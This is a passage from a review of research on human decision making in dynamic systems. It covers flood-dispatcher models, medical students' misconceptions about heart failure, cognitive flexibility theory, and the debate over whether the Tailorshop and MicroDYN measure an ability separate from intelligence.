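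Lebiere and two colleagues then adapted the model to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Ten pairs of people cooperated with each other in 55 per cent of rounds and betrayed each other in 30 per cent. Ten pairs of models cooperated in 54 per cent and betrayed each other in 32 per cent. The models also reproduced the split between pairs that nearly always cooperated and pairs that nearly always betrayed each other. For ten other games, with only the payoffs changed, the correlation between the models' results and people's was 0.825. The models thus behave like people in general, but it is harder to predict what one particular partner will do.

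Gonzalez (2023), in *Building Human-Like Artificial Agents*, argues that software meant to help people should be able to predict their mistakes. In a 2022 cyber defence study she cites, machine-learning programs found better solutions when they used a model of people's actual choices than when they assumed that people are rational. She also says that the theory "remains vague" in places, and that researchers mostly compare models with the average of many people when they should compare them with individuals.

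Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison person by person in *Computational Modeling of Human Adaptation in Urban Infrastructure Management under Extreme Conditions*. In their microworld, 51 people acted as dispatchers on a flooding subway line. They saw the water level at two stations, guessed the level on the track between them, and decided within 20 seconds whether to let a train through. They lost 10 points for holding a train back and 50 for letting one into a flood, which also ended the episode. Everyone played ten episodes of up to ten rounds and saw the true level after each round. For each person, Lou and colleagues ran an instance-based model through the same floods 30 times, with decay set to the customary 0.5. One part of the model estimated the water level, and the other used that estimate to decide whether to let the train through.

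The model and the person made the same choice in 39 per cent of rounds in the first episode, when the model was too cautious because its initial memories came from severe floods. Agreement peaked at 63 per cent in the middle episodes, fell to 47 per cent in the eighth and recovered to 59 per cent by the tenth. Even the peak is modest, since two people choosing by coin toss would agree 50 per cent of the time.

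Lou and colleagues trace the fall to the seventh episode, in which at least 44 of the 51 participants trapped a train. People began to overestimate the water and hold back trains that could have passed safely, while the model's guesses kept improving. Lou and colleagues attribute the difference to the shock of failure, which the model cannot feel. But the overestimates had already grown during the seventh episode, before that episode's accidents, since a trapped train ended the episode. Only the changes in the eighth episode can be a reaction to those accidents.

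The model's settings may also explain part of the gap. A model that forgets as fast as the one fitted to the tournament data would give a recent accident more weight, and might become over-cautious without any emotion. Lou and colleagues used one set of standard values, so their results cannot separate the effects of shock from those of fast forgetting. Using the theory to judge human decisions also carries some risk of circularity, because agreement then counts as evidence for the theory and disagreement as evidence of human bias.

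Lou and colleagues suggest running such a model alongside a real dispatcher and alerting the dispatcher when their choices differ, once researchers have tested it with professionals. At its best, the model chose differently from people in more than a third of rounds. Agreement would not have meant that a decision was sound either, because participants made the better of the two choices less than half the time even in their best episode.

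## Heart failure as medical students understand it: the reductive bias

An operator who remembers enough past cases can run a familiar plant without knowing how it works, but a doctor with an unusual patient needs a model of the body. Brehmer listed having a model of the system as one of four conditions for controlling it. Microworld experiments often show that participants have a wrong model but seldom show where it came from, because most participants have spent only an hour or two with the system.

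Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues (1992), in *Knowledge Acquisition for Application*, studied people who had known their system for much longer: medical students who had recently taken a course on the heart and blood vessels. Rand Spiro was an educational psychologist at the University of Illinois, and his main co-workers, Paul Feltovich and Richard Coulson, taught at Southern Illinois University's medical school. The students answered questions and had no simulation to control, but the heart is also a dynamic system. The blood in it is a stock that rises and falls with every beat, and what the heart pumps out affects what flows back in.

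### Why a failing heart pumps weakly

In heart failure, the heart still beats but pumps too little blood for the body's needs. Understanding what the students got wrong requires knowing how a muscle pulls.

Muscle fibres contain thick and thin filaments that lie side by side. Tiny arms on the thick filaments grip the thin ones, pull them towards the middle, let go and grip again, which shortens the fibre. The force depends partly on overlap, because an arm can only grip a thin filament that lies within reach. It also depends on activation, the chemical process that determines how many of the arms within reach pull.

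Suppose a piece of muscle has 100 arms, all within reach of a thin filament. A leg muscle working at full strength uses all 100. Stretching it until only 60 can reach cuts its force by 40 per cent. Heart muscle never works at full activation, so it might use 50 arms in a normal beat. If its chemistry goes wrong and only 30 pull, it also loses 40 per cent of its force, although all 100 can still reach.

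Most of the students said that heart failure occurs because the heart gets too big, which stretches its muscle fibres until the filaments hardly overlap. According to Spiro and colleagues, the real cause is impaired activation. The muscle of a failing heart is sick and does not get enough energy to do its job, though physiologists had not yet worked out all the details. The heart gets larger as a result of failing. The surrounding tissue keeps its fibres from stretching as far as the students thought. An overloaded heart also adds new contracting units end to end, which returns each unit to a more normal length.

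### Two hours with each student

Spiro and colleagues chose their topics by asking medical teachers which concepts were both important in practice and difficult for students. They first polled staff at their own school and then surveyed medical schools across the United States and Canada.

They interviewed each student alone for about two hours per concept and recorded the session. The interviewer first asked what analogies or models the student used to think about the concept, then invited them to discuss it freely, so that later questions could not give away the answer. The interviewer then asked about basic definitions, then about how the parts fit together, and finally posed clinical problems.

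Of 28 first- and second-year students, 18 (64 per cent) said that overstretching causes heart failure, alone or with other causes. Spiro and colleagues counted only clear statements, so the true share may be higher. The error was more common among second-year students (11 of 14) than first-year students (7 of 14), but the groups were so small that the difference could easily be due to chance. Some experienced heart doctors gave the same explanation.

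The students' exam results would not have revealed the problem. In an earlier study of students who had just finished the course on the heart, the same researchers found no positive correlation between scores on memory tests and scores on tests of either deep understanding or clinical application.

In *Conceptual Understanding of Complex Biomedical Concepts* (1992), David Kaufman of McGill University in Montreal put questions about blood flow to people with an even wider range of experience, from a premedical student to cardiologists. Their models of the circulation improved with expertise, but he found significant misconceptions at every level.

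### Four half-truths

The overstretching theory combines four beliefs, each of which is partly true.

1. **A muscle's force depends on overlap.** When physiologists stretch a single leg-muscle fibre to different lengths, its force rises with length, levels off and then falls. Lost overlap explains the fall. Students assume that a mechanical cause also explains why short fibres are weak, but a short fibre is weak because it shuts down its own activation. If experimenters override the shutdown, it pulls about as hard as a fibre of medium length.
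2. **Heart muscle works like leg muscle.** Both have the same filaments and arms. But heart fibres break or suffer permanent damage before they reach most of the lengths at which leg muscle weakens, so the graph for heart muscle has no falling part. Heart muscle also only twitches, whereas leg muscle can hold a contraction.
3. **The whole heart behaves like one of its fibres.** A heart that holds more blood beats harder, and the graph looks much like the one for a fibre. But fibres lengthen far less than the volume grows. If the heart were a hollow ball, doubling the volume inside would make the fibres around it only 26 per cent longer. Most of the extra force comes from activation.
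4. **Failing hearts are large.** Doctors even use the size of the heart to judge how severe the failure is. But the students concluded that the heart fails because it is large.

These beliefs form a chain of reasoning, but Spiro and colleagues describe them as a network, because each makes the others easier to believe. For example, some textbook graphs for the whole heart bend downwards at the end, because experimenters had forced in so much blood that they destroyed the muscle. Students who think that heart fibres weaken when stretched will see the bend as confirmation, and seeing the bend makes that belief easier to adopt in the first place. Length, volume and enlargement are also all kinds of size, so size seems to matter everywhere.

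The researchers consider the network strong mainly because it overrode the students' main textbook, which gave the correct explanation and did not mention overstretching in its chapter on heart failure. But another respected textbook did blame overstretching, and Spiro and colleagues had often seen teachers do the same. Many of the 18 students may simply have believed what a teacher told them.

### Where the half-truths came from

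Spiro and colleagues trace the errors partly to examples that scientists chose for convenience. The classic graph of force against length comes from a frog's hind-leg muscle, which is large and easy to mount, and British law on animal experiments did not count frogs as animals. For the heart, experimenters used a small muscle that controls the valves because it is straight enough to mount, although it does not pump blood. They then used drugs to make it hold a contraction, as leg muscle does. Each choice was sensible in the laboratory, but together they hid how heart muscle differs from leg muscle.

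Simplified teaching adds to the problem. The usual graphs show force at a single level of activation, because a printed page has only two dimensions. Textbooks also cover the heart's growth and its failure in separate chapters. Spiro and colleagues call this a "conspiracy of convenience", since simple material is easier to teach, learn and test.

Everyday analogies are another source of misunderstanding. Many students imagine the arms in a muscle as a rowing crew. This explains the pulling well, but it also suggests that short fibres are weak for a mechanical reason, because their arms get tangled like oars in a boat that is too short. Others compare a failing heart to a saggy balloon. The comparison doesn't explain why the heart failed, so students assume that stretching caused it.

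An analogy can mislead people even when they know it is wrong. Teachers often compare blood vessels to household pipes, in which water under steady pressure meets only resistance. The students knew that blood vessels are not rigid, but they still tended to ignore two things besides resistance that oppose blood flow: the stretching of the vessels and the effort of speeding up the blood at every beat. Spiro and colleagues found such errors even when teachers and textbooks had warned about an analogy's limits.

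Dörner, by contrast, thought that analogies helped his better participants. Both views may be right, because a mayor can see from the simulated town's response that an analogy is wrong, while a student who pictures a rowing crew may have no reason to question the analogy.

The interviews show that the error was common, but the researchers inferred its origins. They could have tested their explanation by teaching one group of students about heart muscle without mentioning frogs or rowing crews.

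### The reductive bias

Spiro, Feltovich and Coulson use the term reductive bias for people's general tendency to understand complex material as simpler, more static and more separable than it is. Feltovich, Spiro and Coulson (1991), in *Learning, Teaching and Testing for Complex Conceptual Understanding*, list eight dimensions on which concepts differ in difficulty. They expect people to adopt a misconception more easily when it is at the simple end of a dimension and the truth is at the other. Most of the examples below come from their medical students.

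| The truth is | People take it to be | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | Static | Treating the amount of blood pumped per minute as a fixed volume of blood |
| Continuous | Discrete | Treating acid and base as two opposite states instead of points on one scale |
| Simultaneous | Sequential | Following blood around the body in steps, although it moves everywhere at once |
| Interactive | Separable | Expecting a fibre to behave in the heart as it does alone in a laboratory |
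| Organic (a property of the whole) | Mechanical (an agent acts on a part) | Thinking that vessels stretch because the nervous system orders them to |
| Abstract | Concrete | Picturing blood pressure as the weight of water in a bucket |
| Dependent on conditions | Universal | Explaining every case of high blood pressure by resistance in the vessels |
| Non-linear | Linear | Assuming that a larger fish stock always grows faster |

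Hey and colleagues suspected that some of their participants held the belief in the last example. Many other microworld errors fit the table. People who copy the shape of a flow when they draw a stock treat a changing quantity as something simpler. Dörner's participants who neglected side effects treated connected problems as separate.

Such errors can lead to bad medical decisions. One student reasoned that vomiting removes acid and diarrhoea removes bicarbonate, a base, so a patient is better off having both because they balance out. The student had considered acidity separately from everything else in the body, including the water the patient would lose through both.

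Some people may be more prone to the bias than others. Spiro and colleagues gave 60 medical students a long questionnaire about how the world works and how people learn. Across 15 quite different questions, some students consistently preferred the simple option and others the complex one. The questionnaire alone does not show that students who preferred the simple options made more mistakes about the heart.

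The reductive bias describes errors better than it predicts them. It includes both treating different things as the same, such as heart and leg muscle, and treating connected things as unrelated, so almost any misunderstanding counts as a simplification. The eight dimensions allow a firmer test, because researchers could rate new concepts on them before teaching and then check whether students make more mistakes about the concepts with high ratings.

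### How a simple model survives contrary evidence

A wrong model does harm when students hold on to it despite the facts, and Spiro and colleagues describe several ways in which they do this. Suppose a student who believes that overstretching causes heart failure reads that a failing heart is short of energy.

- **Not noticing.** The student already has a satisfying explanation and passes over the sentence.
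- **Reinterpreting.** The student decides that the heart is short of energy because stretched fibres waste it, so the new fact seems to support the old theory.
- **Patching.** The student adds lack of energy as a second cause and keeps overstretching as the first. Some of the 18 students did mix overstretching with other causes.
- **Keeping facts apart.** The student accepts the sentence in a discussion of muscle chemistry but does not apply it to heart failure. Many students could explain activation correctly when an interviewer asked about it directly, then left it out when they explained why hearts fail.
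- **Limiting the scope.** The student accepts a general principle but thinks that it applies only in special cases. Some students believed that only small blood vessels have resistance.

Students who do this are not necessarily being stubborn. If a respected textbook and several teachers support a theory, it is reasonable to doubt a single sentence that contradicts it. But someone who patches the theory each time it is contradicted never sees how much evidence has built up against it.

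### Cognitive flexibility theory

Spiro and his co-workers call their remedy cognitive flexibility theory. *Cognitive Flexibility Theory* (Spiro, Coulson and colleagues, 1988) applies it to material that is complex and ill-structured, meaning that cases with the same name differ so much that no single rule covers them. For example, one patient's high blood pressure may come from narrow vessels and another's from hormones. Students should therefore see the same material several times from different angles, learn concepts through real cases and practise combining pieces of knowledge for each new case.

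For muscles, the theory recommends several analogies, each of which corrects a fault in another. The rowing crew explains the pulling, but oars slip through water, while the arms in a muscle grip something and move it. A turnbuckle, which draws two rods together when turned, shows this better. Neither explains why a fibre cannot stretch indefinitely, but a woven finger trap does, because it tightens when pulled. Students then combine the useful parts in a single picture.

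The researchers tested the theory's main idea on high-school students, using a text about the 20th century that covered subjects such as Freud and mass production. One group read the text three times under the same chapter headings, as in an ordinary textbook. The other group read the same cases without the headings, paired differently each time, with comments on what each pair had in common. The table shows how much each group improved on its pre-reading score.

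| Test | Same chapters each time | New pairs each time |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering the text | 83% | 42% |
| Remembering the gist of new quotations about the century | 28% | 129% |

The second test measures transfer, because the students had not seen the quotations before. The result suggests that a fixed structure helps people repeat what they have read, while a varied structure helps them understand something new.

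The size of the effect is uncertain. Spiro and colleagues report neither the starting scores nor the number of students, and percentage gains depend heavily on the starting point. A gain of 13 points is 130 per cent for a group that starts at 10 but 28 per cent for one that starts at 46. The second group also had something new to read each time, which may have kept its attention better. Several similar experiments showed the same trend, but the differences were often small. Spiro and colleagues expect larger benefits over a whole course, because students need to know a good deal before the connections become useful.

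They used the same principles to build computer programs about heart medicine, military strategy and the film *Citizen Kane*. A student using the film program can choose a theme, such as the idea that wealth corrupts, and watch every scene in which it appears, with comments on how its meaning changes. In a separate study, one version of such a program led to better transfer, while another with added computer drill led to better memory for facts.

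None of these experiments tested whether applying the theory prevents the mistake about heart failure that helped inspire it, and none had participants control a system. Remembering the gist of a quotation is a very different task from choosing a drug for a patient with heart failure.

### Whether beginners should start with a simple model

The usual argument for simplification is that beginners cannot take in everything at once, so a teacher should start with a simple model and add complications step by step, challenging the old model along the way. Microworld research offers some support for this, including Dörner's argument about limited capacity and the benefit of slow practice at the water purification plant.

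Spiro and colleagues agree that complexity can confuse people who are not ready for it and that simple material should be taught simply. But they claim that when a concept is important and complex, starting with a simple model causes problems that appear only later, when that model interferes with further learning. Teachers who test students soon after a lesson will see the benefit of starting simply but not these problems.

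They suggest starting with a small piece of a real case that keeps its complications, so that students have less to learn without picking up anything false. They also suggest giving simple explanations and reminding students of the explanations' limits at every step. This second suggestion fits poorly with their own finding that students keep the simple picture even after warnings.

The interviews are not enough to answer the question, because every student had been through ordinary teaching and there was no comparison group. A student who began with the full account of the heart might have understood it better, or understood nothing. The experiment with high-school students, who were probably closer to beginners than the medical students were, gives some evidence for both sides, because the varied text improved their transfer but halved their gain in remembering facts.

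A fair test would randomly assign new medical students to begin with either simple models or small, realistic cases, then interview them all two years later. If the students who began with simple models explained heart failure equally well, the early simplification would have done no lasting harm. If they did worse, the researchers would still need to check how many of the students who began with realistic cases had given up.

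## The Tailorshop and MicroDYN: complex problem solving and intelligence

Some medical students avoided the mistake about heart failure that most of their classmates made, and in nearly every microworld a few participants did far better than the rest. Dietrich Dörner and his colleagues rejected the explanation that these people were simply more intelligent. Psychologists still disagree about whether complex problem solving is a separate ability that intelligence tests don't measure.

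### The shirt factory

Dörner's group found almost no link between people's intelligence test scores and their success in governing Lohhausen. In 1981 Wiebke Putz-Osterloh reported the same for the Tailorshop, a simulated company that makes and sells shirts. Dörner designed the Tailorshop, which became the most widely used German microworld. Each month the participant buys machines and material, hires workers, and sets the price of shirts and the advertising budget. In one extended version the participant sets ten variables and the program calculates another 17. Cutting wages to save money can backfire because it lowers the workers' motivation, and the factory then makes fewer shirts.

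According to Süß and Kretzschmar's *Impact of Cognitive Abilities and Prior Knowledge on Complex Problem Solving Performance* (2018), Dörner's group spoke derisively of "test intelligence". The group saw test questions, like the laboratory puzzles they had given up, as too simple and static to have much in common with running a town or a company. They took the near-zero correlations between intelligence test scores and microworld performance as evidence that microworlds measure a different ability, which Dörner called operative intelligence.

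The correlations alone cannot support that conclusion, because a score that depended entirely on luck would also be unrelated to intelligence. To establish a separate ability, researchers would have to show that people who do well in one microworld also do well in others, or in demanding work outside the laboratory. Süß and Kretzschmar point out that the early researchers offered no such evidence.

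### Why the early correlations were so low

Part of the answer lies in reliability, which is how closely two measurements of the same thing agree. Unreliable scores weaken a correlation by a predictable amount:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the microworld score)

Suppose the true correlation between intelligence and skill at running the factory is 0.5 and the intelligence test has a reliability of 0.9. If the factory score has a reliability of only 0.2, researchers will observe a correlation of about 0.21. If its reliability is 0.67, they will observe about 0.39.

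The figure of 0.67 comes from a 1990 study in Berlin, in which Heinz-Martin Süß and his colleagues had 137 school pupils run two versions of the factory with different starting conditions and correlated the two results. Earlier researchers had usually given each person a single run, in which a bad decision in the first month can spoil the eleven that follow. But if single runs were as reliable as those in Berlin, a true correlation of 0.5 with intelligence would still have been visible, so unreliability explains the early results only if the early scores were much less reliable. They may have been, because Süß's group had corrected faults in the scoring before their study.

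Many participants were also university students, whose intelligence varies less than that of the whole population. If the correlation in the population is 0.43, it falls to about 0.23 in a group whose test scores vary half as much. In a study of 30 such people, a correlation of that size would usually not be statistically significant.

Transparency matters as well. Putz-Osterloh and Gerd Lüer found, also in 1981, that test scores did predict success among participants who had a diagram of the links between the factory's variables. The diagram makes the task more like an intelligence test, because people can reason from the links without having to discover them first. In 2005 Stephan Kröner and two colleagues got a similar result with MultiFlux, a simulated machine. They showed participants its correct structure and asked them to reach a target in a single step. Reasoning scores correlated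 with success at 0.48, though there was no comparison group without the diagram.

The Berlin study also showed that the correlation between intelligence and success in the factory depends on which abilities the test measures. General intelligence correlated with success at 0.22, but reasoning alone correlated at 0.34. A general score also includes memory and speed, which were almost unrelated to success.

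Knowledge mattered at least as much. Before the pupils ran the factory, Süß's group tested their knowledge of economics and of the Tailorshop, which the pupils had explored a year earlier. One test item, for example, was the false statement that the price of shirts rises and falls by chance. Together the knowledge tests explained 34 per cent of the differences in performance. Once the researchers took knowledge into account, reasoning had no significant direct effect. Pupils who reason well may have learned more economics at school, or they may be better at applying what they know to a new company.

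### A system in three equations

The Tailorshop is like an intelligence test with a single question, because a person who misunderstands it gets one bad result. Samuel Greiff and Joachim Funke developed MicroDYN to avoid this problem. It replaces the single large system with eight to ten tiny ones, each of which has up to three inputs and three outputs and takes about five minutes. Each system has a cover story, such as feeding a cat or training a handball team, but the labels don't reveal how the inputs affect the outputs. The handball coach chooses amounts of "training A", "training B" and "training C".

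Wüstenberg, Greiff and Funke (2011), in *Complex problem solving*, gave eight such systems to 222 students in Heidelberg. The last one follows these rules:

next X = X + 2 × A

next Y = Y + 2 × A

next Z = 1.33 × Z + 2 × C

The student sets the inputs A, B and C with sliders that run from −2 to 2, and the program displays the outputs X, Y and Z. Input A raises both X and Y, and input B has no effect. Input C raises Z, which also grows by a third each round on its own.

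MicroDYN follows Funke's two-phase procedure. Students first have about three minutes to explore the system and draw its links as arrows. The best method is to vary one thing at a time. Suppose all three outputs start at 10 and the student first runs a round with every slider at zero:

| Round | Input changed | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 10 | 10 | 13.3 |
| 2 | A set to 2 | 14 | 14 | 17.7 |
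| 3 | B set to 2 | 14 | 14 | 23.5 |
| 4 | C set to 2 | 14 | 14 | 35.3 |

The first round shows that Z grows by itself. In the second, X and Y both rise by 4, so A affects them, while Z grows only by its usual third. Nothing unusual happens in the third round, so B has no effect. In the fourth, growth alone would have taken Z to 31.3, so the extra 4 must come from C. A student who skipped the first round would see Z rise whichever slider they moved, and might draw arrows to it from all three inputs. A student who moved A and C together would see every output rise and could not tell which input was responsible.

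In the control phase, the program shows the correct diagram and sets a target for each output. The student has four steps and about two minutes to reach the targets. For example, to hold Z at 6, the student has to set C to −1, because Z would otherwise grow by about 2 each round and this input lowers it by 2.

### What the students managed

Wüstenberg and colleagues scored whether students varied each input alone at least once, whether their diagram was completely correct, and whether they reached all the targets.

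| System | Varied one thing at a time | Drew the correct diagram | Reached the targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 (inputs affect outputs, nothing else) | 74–90% | 81–90% | 47–76% |
| 6 (one output grows by itself) | 89% | 21% | 47% |
| 7 (one output affects another) | 90% | 29% | 52% |
| 8 (the system above) | 90% | 7% | 70% |

On the systems after the first and easiest, students who did not vary one thing at a time drew a correct diagram only 3.4 per cent of the time. Almost everyone used this method on the last three systems, but most of the diagrams were still wrong. Students rarely worked out that an output was changing by itself or because of another output.

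Students with higher scores on Raven's matrices drew better diagrams and reached more targets. Reasoning explained 39 per cent of the differences in knowledge and 31 per cent of those in control. When Wüstenberg and colleagues added knowledge to the calculation, reasoning no longer had a direct effect on control, so they concluded that intelligent students control a system better because they learn more about it first. This is similar to the result with the shirt factory, but it is harder to interpret because everyone saw the correct diagram before the control phase, including students who had drawn a wrong one. The students who drew good diagrams may have controlled the systems better because they were good at working with diagrams of this kind.

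### Grades beyond reasoning

The strongest argument that complex problem solving is a separate ability from reasoning is that MicroDYN predicts differences in school grades that reasoning tests don't. Among the 222 students, reasoning alone explained 12 per cent of the differences in grades, MicroDYN alone explained 10 per cent, and the two together explained 18 per cent. Of the MicroDYN scores, only the knowledge score added to what reasoning predicted. Wüstenberg and colleagues think this is because school mostly requires pupils to acquire knowledge and seldom requires them to control anything.

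They argue that MicroDYN measures something ordinary intelligence tests leave out, because those tests never require people to produce the information needed for the answer. Other work with simulations also suggests this. In 2000, German pupils taking part in PISA, the international comparison of 15-year-olds run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), also worked on a simulated space shuttle. Their results on the simulation correlated at 0.25 to 0.48 with their scores in mathematics, reading and science, although these correlations were not adjusted for intelligence.

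The gain of six percentage points may simply reflect a gap in the reasoning test, not a new ability. Raven's matrices use only visual patterns, so a pupil who is good with numbers but poor with patterns will do better at school than the matrices predict, and may also do better at MicroDYN. In *When Less Is Less*, Funke, Fischer and Holt (2017), one of whom helped develop MicroDYN, report that the advantage of such tests often disappears once researchers control for reasoning, and shrinks further when they measure intelligence broadly.

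*Working Memory, Fluid Reasoning, and Complex Problem Solving* (2021) shows that the correlation between complex problem solving and reasoning can depend heavily on which reasoning test is used. It uses data from FSYS, a simulated forestry company with 85 variables and invented tree species, so knowledge of real forests does not help. Success, measured as a combination of control and knowledge, correlated at 0.42 with reasoning about figures and 0.38 with reasoning about numbers, but only 0.15 with reasoning about words. A researcher who used only the verbal test could have concluded that managing the simulated forest required an ability separate from reasoning.

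The outcome being predicted also matters. In *What Can We Learn from “Not Much More than g”?*, Murphy (2017) draws on decades of hiring research, in which tests of specific skills rarely improved on general intelligence as a predictor of job performance. He thinks researchers gave up on specific skills too early, partly because they judged them by broad outcomes such as overall performance, which favour broad tests. If complex problem solving is a distinct skill, it should show up more clearly in tasks that call for it, such as getting an unfamiliar machine to work, than in average grades.

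### Four decades of correlations

In *Complex problem solving and intelligence*, Stadler, Becker and colleagues (2015) combined 47 studies with a total of 13,740 participants and found an average correlation of 0.43 between complex problem solving and general intelligence, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.49. The early claim that intelligence does not matter is therefore wrong. However, the two scores share only about 18 per cent of their variation. The rest could reflect a separate ability, but also knowledge, luck and poor measurement.

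The correlation with intelligence was 0.58 for sets of small systems like MicroDYN and 0.34 for realistic simulations like the Tailorshop. The tests psychologists now use most often to measure complex problem solving as a separate ability are therefore the ones that correlate more strongly with intelligence. Süß and Kretzschmar attribute the difference to the higher reliability of the small systems and to prior knowledge, which helps people run a simulated shirt factory but not a system whose inputs are called A, B and C.

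They also object to how the studies were grouped. One category contained both the forestry company, where knowledge of the subject does not help, and a virtual chemistry laboratory, where it does, so its averages are a poor guide to any single simulation.

### One ability or several

Süß and Kretzschmar set four conditions for recognising a new ability and apply them to the realistic simulations. People's scores should stay fairly stable over time, the ability should show up in different tasks, it should not be fully explained by established abilities, and it should predict something that established abilities do not.

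The pupils in Berlin had also run the Tailorshop a year before the 1990 study. Their results in the two years correlated at 0.49, while their reasoning scores correlated at 0.90. In another study, university students worked on the Tailorshop, a power station and a high-technology company, and their results correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38. Scores on an intelligence test accounted for almost everything the three results had in common. The correlations vanished when researchers controlled for reasoning and for knowledge of each system, which suggests that no separate ability is needed to explain them.

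Wüstenberg and colleagues doubt that conclusion. They argue that a simulation that rewards existing knowledge suppresses the activities that make up problem solving, such as searching for information, and is therefore a poor test of the ability. But if the Tailorshop is a poor test of complex problem solving, its low correlation with intelligence is not evidence for a separate ability either.

The realistic simulations do best on the last condition. In 2001 Martin Kersting predicted how supervisors would rate police officers' work over 20 months. Intelligence uniquely explained 7.3 per cent of the variation in ratings, performance in two simulations 3.9 per cent, and what the officers had learned about the simulated systems 3.0 per cent. These contributions are small but useful to an employer. They do not show that a single ability is responsible, because the simulations may also reward persistence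 or an interest in business.

### Is MicroDYN complex?

In "Sometimes less is more" (2015), Greiff and four colleagues concluded that sets of small systems measure complex problem solving better than traditional microworlds do. Funke and colleagues replied that the comparison was unfair because it set one run of the Tailorshop against 28 tasks from three tests. To make up for having only one run, Greiff's group had treated each month as a separate measurement. But the months are not independent, because a manager who sets up the factory perfectly in the first month can do nothing for the rest of the year and still get a perfect score every month.

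The results were also less clear than the title suggests. After the researchers controlled for reasoning, science grades correlated at 0.13 with success in MicroDYN and 0.12 with success in the Tailorshop, and neither correlation was statistically significant. The highest correlation, 0.22, came from a test with just two tasks, in which the variables switch between states instead of rising and falling. It was not significantly higher than the Tailorshop's, and a result from two tasks hardly supports the argument that a good test needs many.

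Funke and colleagues mainly object that MicroDYN's tasks are too alike and too simple to represent complex problems. A test of 20 nearly identical questions is very reliable, because anyone who can answer one can answer the rest, but it measures something narrow. In their view, MicroDYN mostly measures intelligence and a method that pupils learn in science lessons, varying one thing at a time. Funke and colleagues say this method guarantees a perfect solution in practically all cases. The Heidelberg results contradict this if the method means only moving each slider in turn, but a student who adds one round with every slider at zero has a simple procedure that handles most of the difficulties.

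Varying one thing at a time fails in the Tailorshop. A manager with ten variables to set would need ten months to try each alone, and participants usually get only six months to explore. The factory also keeps changing, and some effects appear late. The manager has to choose a few things to test, which requires some idea of how a company works. Greiff's group gave a business consultant restructuring a company as an example of complex problem solving, but Funke and colleagues doubt that any consultant could do this by varying one thing at a time.

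When Funke and colleagues wrote in 2017, they knew of only three published studies that had tested working people with the small systems. One found no relation between test scores and the complexity of people's jobs, and another found that the scores explained about 1 per cent of the differences in wages beyond other factors. Two studies of the Tailorshop had reported correlations of 0.22 and 0.29 with job ratings after controlling for reasoning. Because these studies covered different jobs, they can't establish which test is better, but they do count against the claim that the small systems are more valid in general. Funke and colleagues recommended testing people whose work involves complex problems, such as managers, political advisers and scientists.

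The dispute has practical consequences because MicroDYN tasks are now used outside research. PISA used tasks of this kind in its 2012 survey to assess pupils' general problem-solving skills, and a publisher sells a test based on MicroDYN. If the tasks mainly reward a method from science lessons, a country could raise its score by teaching that method without making its pupils better at handling complex problems. Funke and colleagues warn that it would be easy to train people for the test, which is a particular risk when employers use it to choose staff.

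### How people explore the small systems

The program records every move of a slider, so researchers can study how people arrive at an answer as well as whether it is right. *Shedding Light on the Still Fuzzy Relationship* (Weise, 2024), a dissertation at Saarland University, brings together three such studies.

The first, from 2020, tested an older idea that intelligence matters most when people know something about a problem but not too much. A person who knows nothing about a task may be lost however intelligent they are, and a person who knows it well can apply a routine. As students worked through five small systems, they increasingly varied one thing at a time, and the correlation between their intelligence and their success first rose and then fell, as the idea predicts. This may help explain why earlier studies disagreed, since the same test can give a high or low correlation depending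 on how much people have already learned. However, a correlation also falls when nearly everyone succeeds, and five tasks show the shape of the curve only roughly.

The second study, from 2022, was about outputs that change by themselves, which had been too hard for most of the students in Heidelberg. Students who tested for this early, by running a round with all the inputs at zero, did better at finding the structure and at reaching the targets. More intelligent students were more likely to run this test early, which explained part of their advantage in finding the structure. In the control phase, students did better if they had identified the changes correctly, whether early or late.

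In the third study, which Weise and his colleagues had submitted to a journal by 2024, students wasted fewer steps as they moved from one system to the next. Among students who explored thoroughly, by varying each input alone, those who repeated unnecessary steps had about the same intelligence and success as those who did not. Thoroughness was associated with both intelligence and success.

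## What the experiments share and how far they can be trusted

From Dörner's town to MicroDYN, researchers have set people very different tasks. The table compares nine bodies of experiments on six points.

| System | What participants could not see | What came late | Yardstick | Participants | Better with practice? | Able to explain the system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lohhausen and Moro | Most links between variables | Side effects, by years | Other participants | Students and managers | Not tested | Not measured |
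| Sugar factory | The rule | Nothing, or one turn | Turns on target | Mostly students | A little | Mostly not |
| Beer game | What customers bought | Deliveries, by weeks | Computed benchmark, simple rules | Students and executives | Yes, over 20 games | Mostly not after one game |
| Bathtub and department store | Nothing | Nothing, in most tasks | Correct answer | Mostly students | Slowly, after repeated marking | Many could not |
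| Fishery and reindeer | How the stock grows | Full cost of overuse | Computed optimum | Fisheries staff, students and others | Mostly one attempt each | Decisions suggest not |
| Forest fire and cold store | How long actions take | Crews, reports, effect of the dial | Smallest possible loss, other participants | Mostly students | Partly | Some good controllers could not |
| Water purification plant | When water would arrive | Results, until the deadline | Share of water on time | Mostly students | Yes | Not measured |
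| Heart failure | Chemistry of the muscle | No control task | Physiologists' account | Medical students | Second-years did no better | 64% gave a wrong cause |
| Tailorshop and MicroDYN | Links between variables | Some effects in the Tailorshop | Other participants, targets reached | Mostly pupils and students | Yes, at exploring small systems | Simple links only |

### Where the cases agree

Missing information made people do worse, but it explains only part of the difficulty. In the department-store experiment, people could see every figure, and most still could not tell when the store was fullest. This was partly because of the task's format. Participants who knew exactly how a resource grew and how much was left still lost 13 per cent of the possible catch.

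Fixed rules often do as well as people or better. Passing on each order unchanged beats most beer-game teams, and always hiring 900 workers beats the average student in the sugar factory. Hsiao and Richardson's *In Search of Theories of Dynamic Decision Making* reviewed 33 experimental studies published between 1978 and 1997, including two from 1981 in which people did about as well as rules that received no feedback and could not adapt. People may do worse than a fixed rule because they follow a poor rule of their own or because they follow a good one inconsistently. In Sterman's machine-making industry, the rule itself seems to be at fault, because a computer that applied the average participant's rule with perfect consistency still produced booms and slumps.

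Delays impair performance more consistently than any other feature of the tasks. Hsiao and Richardson name only one study in which delays did not make people perform worse, a 1978 experiment by Broadbent and Aston with a simulated economy. This agreement is more convincing because the tasks have so little else in common. The computer person follows one simple equation, while the machine-making industry is non-linear and amplifies its own orders.

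### Where they conflict

Links between variables helped people in one experiment and hindered them in another. In 1980 Mackinnon and Wearing had people run a simulated welfare system. They expected participants to do worse when the system's parts affected one another, but participants did better. In Funke's small simulated ecosystem, such links hindered people more than delay did.

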